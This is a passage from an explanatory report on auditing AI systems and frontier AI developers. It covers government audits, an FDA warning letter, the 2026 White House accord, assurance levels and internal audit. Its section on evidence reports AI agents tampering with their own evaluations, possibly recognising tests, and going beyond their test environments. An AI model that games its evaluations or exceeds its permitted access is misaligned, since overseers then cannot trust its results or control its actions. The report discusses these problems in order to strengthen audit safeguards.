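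More recent audits in New York suggest that many governments still have more basic problems. In a state audit, the Comptroller found too little central guidance and oversight of AI use by New York State agencies from January 2019 to November 2024, Government Technology reported. The agencies used AI for tasks such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls and catching fraudulent driving licence applications. A 2026 audit of New York City flagged the city's reliance on agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesman pointed out that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools.

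The number of entries on the list doesn't show that the list is complete. An auditor can't examine the performance of an undisclosed system, but could compare the list with purchase records or software licences to find AI tools that the agencies failed to report.

### Unreviewed AI documents at a drug manufacturer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dealt with a different use of AI in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April. The letter followed an October 2025 inspection of the company's factory in Michigan. The company made homeopathic products, which US law treats as drugs, and had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. The AI did not handle individual cases, so it is at most a borderline AI decision system, although a specification sets the limits that decide whether a batch passes.

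The inspectors assessed the company against the federal rules on good manufacturing practice. They examined the factory and its records and questioned the company, which told them about the AI. The FDA found that nobody had properly reviewed the documents for accuracy and compliance with the rules. The company had also sold its products without process validation, meaning it hadn't shown that its manufacturing process reliably produced drugs of the required quality. When the inspectors raised this, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

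The company had not validated its process for making the drugs. The letter describes no test of the AI, and the FDA did not need one to find a violation. The FDA requires an authorised person in the company's quality unit to review and clear any AI output used for this work, and a high benchmark score would not have met that requirement.

Review has limits too. The one AI mistake the letter describes is an omission, which is hard to spot in a document that otherwise reads well. A reviewer could check every sentence of an AI-written procedure, find each one correct, and still overlook a missing step. To find it, the reviewer has to look for each legal requirement in the document, working from a list.

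DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes a letter that it identifies as the first to cite a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI. The case is weak evidence about AI in well-run factories, because the inspectors also saw insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The company had also accepted its suppliers' certificates of analysis without checking that their tests were reliable, which is much like accepting a model supplier's benchmark score without question. It had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter.

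The public version of the letter redacts details about the AI agents. It also doesn't give the number of documents they wrote or list any errors in them, so another company could not use it to judge a particular product.

### What the auditors tested

| Audit | Criteria | Main evidence | Did the auditor run the AI? | What the public report leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 bias audits | Impact ratios, with no minimum | Records from employers and vendors; sometimes test data | Not needed with historical data | Accuracy and run variance; often the version and the job |
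| New York State Comptroller, 2025 | The law and the department's procedures | Interviews, documents, test calls, a second review of 32 companies | No, but it tested the complaints hotline | Any measurement of the hiring tools |
| Digital Services Act audits | The platform's duties under the Act | The platform's records and the auditor's own checks | The rules allow it | Confidential details; error rates are in the platform's own reports |
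| Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022 | The Court's own framework | The agencies' documents and explanations | No, it mainly assessed controls | An error rate for each algorithm |
| FDA warning letter, 2026 | Manufacturing rules | A factory inspection, records and the company's statements | No | Details of the AI and any errors in its documents |

Most Local Law 144 audits relied on figures from the employer or vendor, and much of the information available to readers about moderation errors under the Digital Services Act likewise comes from the platforms. The Dutch audit depended mainly on documents. The FDA inspectors saw the factory themselves but learned about the AI from the company's statements and records. The Comptroller's test calls are the clearest case of auditors sending their own inputs through a live process and counting the results, but they tested a telephone hotline rather than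 an AI system.

### Why auditors test so little

Limited access is one reason. Most employers lease their hiring tools from vendors, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the tool's inner workings or training data. Local Law 144 places its duties on the employer, so the auditor depends on the vendor's cooperation. But limited access is less of an obstacle to measuring results than to explaining them. An auditor who can submit applications and see which ones advance can test for consistency between runs without seeing any code, and can also measure recall if the applications have labels.

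Privacy concerns make it harder to calculate results by group. Applicants can decline to give their race or sex, and some employers would rather not hold the information. The organisation can collect it separately from the application and give the auditor only anonymous records, but people may still refuse to answer. The auditor should then report the range of possible results, as Gerchick and colleagues did.

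Cost also matters. The department that enforces New York's law said it waited for complaints because its resources were limited. A client that needs only the impact ratios the law requires has little reason to pay a private auditor for more. A law that required a measure of accuracy would change that, but audits would cost more, and the increase would burden small employers most.

Missing labels are probably the hardest problem in auditing hiring tools, because an employer never finds out how the people its tool rejected would have done. An auditor could have two experienced recruiters read a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, without seeing the tool's decisions. Their judgements would be imperfect labels, and the recruiters might share the biases of the people whose past decisions trained the tool. But the auditor could use these labels to estimate roughly how many qualified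 applicants the tool rejects, which can't be calculated from an impact ratio.

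## External and internal audits of frontier AI developers

An auditor can usually define what counts as a mistake for a hiring tool, because the tool does one job. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, sell one model for thousands of jobs. The same model might run the invented bank's complaint sorter, a coding assistant and a chemistry tutor. Nobody can test every use, so audits of these developers concentrate on a few severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and on what the company does to prevent them.

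Sampling is much less useful for severe harms because they are rare. If an auditor runs n independent tests and finds no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. To claim fewer than one failure per million uses with that confidence, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure. At one failure per million uses, a model used 100 million times a day would still fail about 100 times a day. The tests would also have to resemble the requests of people who disguise what they want.

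Evaluators often ask whether a model can do a dangerous task at all. One success is good evidence that it can, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because better instructions, more attempts or extra tools might have led to success.

Developers also use models internally, sometimes long before release. A model that writes the developer's own code could do damage inside the company before any customer uses it, and an audit that began at release would miss this. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes that auditors assess the whole organisation, including internal deployment, information security and how it makes safety decisions.

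Few outsiders can repeat the tests, which may require a version of the model without its safeguards, a great deal of computing power, or weapons knowledge that governments restrict. Sometimes the criteria are also secret. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, the White House had no plans in August 2026 to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, and only a select group of companies would know the details. Outsiders would therefore learn very little from a public statement that a model had "passed".

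### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

The accord commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes at length:

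1. The company runs "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
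3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work, receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord adds no legal duties. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, though the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms more bluntly as "Press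 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A control can be "operating as intended" and still be too weak. Suppose a developer intends its staff to review 1% of the sessions in which AI agents work on company systems, and the auditor confirms from the records that they did. The third layer then has a clean result, even if 1% is far too few to catch a dangerous session. To cover this, the engagement terms would have to require the auditor to assess whether the controls are adequately designed, as well as whether they operate as intended.

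Either an auditor or an evaluator could also satisfy the wording of the third layer, though they do different work. An evaluator might measure how well a model can carry out a cyberattack without looking at the company's approval records, while an accountant might review those records without measuring that ability.

### The dates set in December

The accord had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House's statement.

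| Due by | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company that monitors the safety of its models; engage an outside auditor; publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls; try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan notes that no date exists by which the auditors must finish.

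The companies must, awkwardly, hire auditors a month before they need the standards that the auditors would presumably use as criteria. An accountant working under ISAE 3000 could hardly accept the engagement on 31 December unless the company had at least a draft to assess. A sensible first engagement might be a review of the draft standards, as long as the auditor doesn't write them.

A report on whether controls worked over time will take longer. If a company's controls start on 31 January 2027 and the auditor wants six months of records, the period ends in late July. A much earlier report would mostly describe the design of the controls, or cover a very short period.

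### What the accord leaves undefined

Desai (2026), in the Fortune commentary *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, defined criteria and an independent review of the assessors' quality.

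Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on qualifications could bring it business and keep out competitors. Another commercial auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and argues that a credible audit market also protects careful auditors from being undercut. Both auditors have an obvious commercial interest, but readers can see the gaps in the accord's text themselves.

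Desai's examples include a firm that helps design a developer's controls and later assesses them. The accord's word "independent" might rule this out, or it might only mean that the firm is a separate company. Fees are another problem. The accord has six signatories, so an auditor that loses one as a client loses a sixth of the customers the accord creates, and the other five could easily hear about a harsh report.

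The accord also does not specify how much the auditor may see, what level of assurance the report should give, or what happens if a company disputes a finding. The auditor's reports go to a board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them, so a customer such as the invented bank may learn only that its supplier has an auditor.

### What laws and the EU code require

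| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Outside evaluation or audit |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act | Outside evaluations of the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure of how the developer uses outside assessors |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Similar disclosure |

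None of the three requires a yearly independent audit of the whole developer.

The EU code comes closest to requiring outside tests. The AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones, but doesn't specify who must do the evaluations. Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test these models too. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help increase the supply. After release, signatories also give outside evaluators free access for research. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so signing the American accord is a bigger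 change for Meta than for most of the other signatories.

The nonprofit METR (2025), which tests frontier models, published an example safety framework that any developer may copy. The framework's outline has separate entries for the qualifications of evaluation teams, the resources they get and the use of independent external assessors. An auditor could use those headings to plan questions, but a developer that copied them would still have to do the work they describe.

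California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used outside evaluators very little could apparently comply by saying so. The law's penalties for developers that break their own published frameworks are more useful to auditors, because they give the frameworks some legal force as audit criteria. New York's act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's.

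The quality of those criteria depends on how the developer drafts them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies express "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight, which give an auditor little to check. The policies of xAI and the smaller developer Magic rely more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most others do. Numerical benchmarks are easier to audit, but they can encourage a developer to manage the score, and the scoring may be faulty.

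### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and co-authors propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an audit of a frontier developer can establish. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now leads a nonprofit that promotes such audits.

| Level | Access | Methods | Duration | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information about a system | Tests of that system, with heavy reliance on what the company tells the auditor | Short and fixed | Limited, and only if the company is honest |
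| AAL-2 | Much more non-public information, including about the organisation | System tests plus a review of company-wide risks, with less reliance on the company's word | Fixed but longer | Moderate |
| AAL-3 | Deep access to systems, records and staff | Independent checks on the company's main claims | Sustained | High, with significant deception by the company unlikely to go unnoticed |
| AAL-4 | Enough to verify claims without trusting the company | Verification designed to withstand deception | Continuous | Very high, enough for rival states to rely on in a treaty |

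*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and the paper treats them mainly as subjects for research.

The scale puts more weight on deception than the accountants' distinction between limited and reasonable assurance does. A financial auditor usually accepts a document as genuine unless there is reason to doubt it. At AAL-4, the auditor would accept nothing on that basis. A government would be unlikely to rely on a rival country's AI company without this standard, though it may seem excessive for a commercial audit.

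Most outside testing today reaches AAL-1 at best. A developer typically gives a specialist organisation or a government institute a few weeks with a model before release. Some developers also provide a version with fewer safeguards, the model's written reasoning, or answers to questions about how they trained it. The testers can seldom check those answers. Most of the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored disclose too little about access for a reader to assign a level.

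Government testing has similar limits. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the federal government access to certain frontier models for 30 days before deployment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Thirty days is enough to test one model seriously but probably too short to learn how a company with thousands of employees makes decisions, and access to the model wouldn't show this anyway.

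The accord's third layer does not fit neatly on the scale. It covers controls over training and deployment, which are a company-wide subject like those in AAL-2, but it promises only the access that the company and its auditor agree on. A company could therefore meet the commitment with an AAL-1 audit or something weaker. The simplest improvement would be for each company to state which level its auditor is aiming for.

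### What each kind of access lets an auditor conclude

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards prevent users from getting serious help with a cyberattack. An auditor could examine the claim with three kinds of access.

With black-box access, the auditor sends requests to the model and reads its answers. One clear failure is enough to disprove the claim. The answers can also support a narrower statement, such as "the deployed system refused 985 of these 1,000 requests". But the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer, and the two have very different consequences if someone steals the model. The auditor also can't be sure that the tested model is the one that customers or the company's own staff use.

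White-box access means the auditor can examine the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and its internal calculations. The auditor may also be able to train the model further. If brief extra training makes the model complete attack tasks it previously refused, a safety claim based on those refusals depends on keeping the weights secure. The auditor can also look for internal signs that the model recognises a test. Methods for reading a model's internal workings are imperfect, so finding no such signs would be fairly weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test.

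Documentary access covers training records, earlier test results, incident reports, approval records and interviews with staff. Auditors can use these to establish facts that testing the model could not, for example that the developer found a weakness in March, released the model in April and repaired the weakness in June. Documents are also the main source of information about internal deployment. But they contain no new measurements of the model, and the company may have left out some documents.

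| Access | Conclusion it can support | Conclusion it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system did, or did not, fail on these tests | The model lacks a dangerous ability |
| White-box | The model keeps, or loses, its safeguards when someone modifies it | The company protects the weights and follows its own rules |
| Documentary | The company knew certain facts and made certain decisions | The model behaves as the documents describe |

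An auditor assessing controls, as under the accord, needs documentary access most, while one assessing whether a model is dangerous needs the other two kinds of access. Studying a model's weights does not reveal who can copy them, so white-box access does not provide the best evidence for every purpose.

### When the tested system can affect the evidence

In 2026 AI agents interfered with their own evaluations.

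Auditors have long worried that a company might alter its records. When they audit AI evaluations, they must also consider whether the system under test altered them, possibly without anyone at the company knowing. If that system is a capable agent, the company's controls over its evidence must include barriers between the agent and everything that determines its result, such as the scorer, the answer key and the logs.

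The auditor should examine the test environment before the score. If the AI agent being tested could have changed the test log, the log is no longer close to an original document. The auditor then needs another record that the agent could not access, ideally one held by a different organisation. Repeating the test or adding items would not fix this problem.

An agent that completes a dangerous task under proper observation has shown that it can do it. A reassuring result is easier to doubt, because the agent might have recognised the test or tampered with its record. If the auditor can't rule this out, the evidence is insufficient, even if every score is excellent.

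Mascellino reported that three of the accord's signatories had disclosed cases in which models went beyond their test environments. The clause on unintended access in the accord's first layer addresses this problem. An external auditor could reasonably begin with the controls on unintended access, because a failure there weakens the developer's evidence about everything else.

### Internal audit inside a frontier developer

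Internal auditors are at a frontier developer all year, while an outside auditor may be there for only a few weeks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines four of the main design choices for an internal team that would give the board independent assurance about controls over catastrophic risk. These are what to audit, who does it, how often, and how much the auditors can see.

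| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Single models, the systems around them, or company-wide governance | A narrow audit can go deep but may miss the cause of a problem |
| Staffing | In-house, outsourced or a mixture | Employees know the company better, while outsiders depend on it less |
| Frequency | Fixed dates, continuous checks or audits after major changes | Frequent audits stay current but take up engineers' time |
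| Access | From summaries to the most sensitive records | Wider access gives better evidence and more ways for secrets to leak |

An audit should probably start with governance and follow particular decisions down to the models. If a developer has a rule that dangerous capabilities stop a release, auditors can trace the approval of each of the last five releases back to the test results. This would show whether the rule was weak, a test was missing, or a manager overruled the rule and the test results.

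Internal audit teams are hard to staff because few people understand both frontier models and auditing, and a developer that finds one may prefer to put that person on the safety team. An outsourced team brings experience from other companies but takes months to learn how the developer works. The best arrangement for most developers seems to be a permanent head of internal audit who hires outside specialists for particular tests. The head of internal audit also needs protection from dismissal by the executives whose work the team examines.

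Yearly audits would be too infrequent for a company that releases new models every few weeks. Continuous monitoring can cover simple facts, such as whether each release has a signed approval, while auditors reserve their time for major changes. A new model that can act on the company's internal systems should trigger an audit regardless of the schedule.

The proposal draws on professional standards and existing research, but includes no results from a developer that has tried the design. It concludes that internal audit can complement outside evaluations and give boards and regulators more confidence. This is plausible, since internal auditors can see patterns across many models and decisions. But outsiders would still have reason to discount the findings, because the company employs the auditors.

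The team in the accord's second layer must check the controls and ensure that the company fixes any problems, so its role is not quite internal audit. If the same people design the fixes and later check them, they are assessing their own work. A developer could avoid this by giving the second-layer job to a risk or compliance team and keeping internal audit separate. The accord mentions internal auditors in its fourth layer, so it allows for both.

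Internal auditors also depend on the board that receives their reports. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors. An independent committee there can demand explanations, but it will have trouble forcing him to delay a model.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access. Training methods are valuable trade secrets, and the few firms able to audit one developer will often also work for its competitors. Model weights are a bigger concern because anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. Some test results would also help an attacker.

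Most audits can avoid moving the weights. The auditor can work in a secure room at the developer, or write the tests and have the developer run them on its own computers while the auditor watches and keeps a copy of the log. Both arrangements protect the model but make the auditor more dependent on the developer's staff, so they suit AAL-1 and AAL-2 better than the higher levels. Cryptographic proofs might one day reduce that dependence, but they are still impractical for models as large as frontier models.

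Auditors usually protect trade secrets with a confidentiality agreement, vetted staff and separate teams for competing clients. Desai argues that assessors must be free to report unfavourable findings. The agreement therefore should not let the developer approve every sentence of the report. The auditor could give the full report to the board committee, and to a regulator where one is involved, and publish a summary that states the scope, the auditor's access, the main findings and what the auditor left out. The developer could ask the auditor to remove technical details from the summary, but not findings.

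Cost is a weaker objection for the six signatories than for smaller developers. A company that spends billions on computing power can pay for an audit, and the main burden may be the time it takes from senior engineers. Desai warns that a very expensive process for smaller companies would leave gaps in the market, and wants expectations to match the risks. The AAL recommendations partly do this by reserving AAL-2 for the most advanced developers.

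Producing enough auditors by 31 December will take more than money. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for rapid growth in auditor capacity, credible oversight of auditors, clear liability rules, incentives that reach developers in other countries, and research that makes AI systems easier to audit. Liability rules are the most likely of these to change auditors' behaviour soon, because an auditor who could be sued over a careless report has a reason to refuse a narrow scope. But if liability were unlimited, insurers might refuse to cover the work, and the six companies would struggle to hire anyone.
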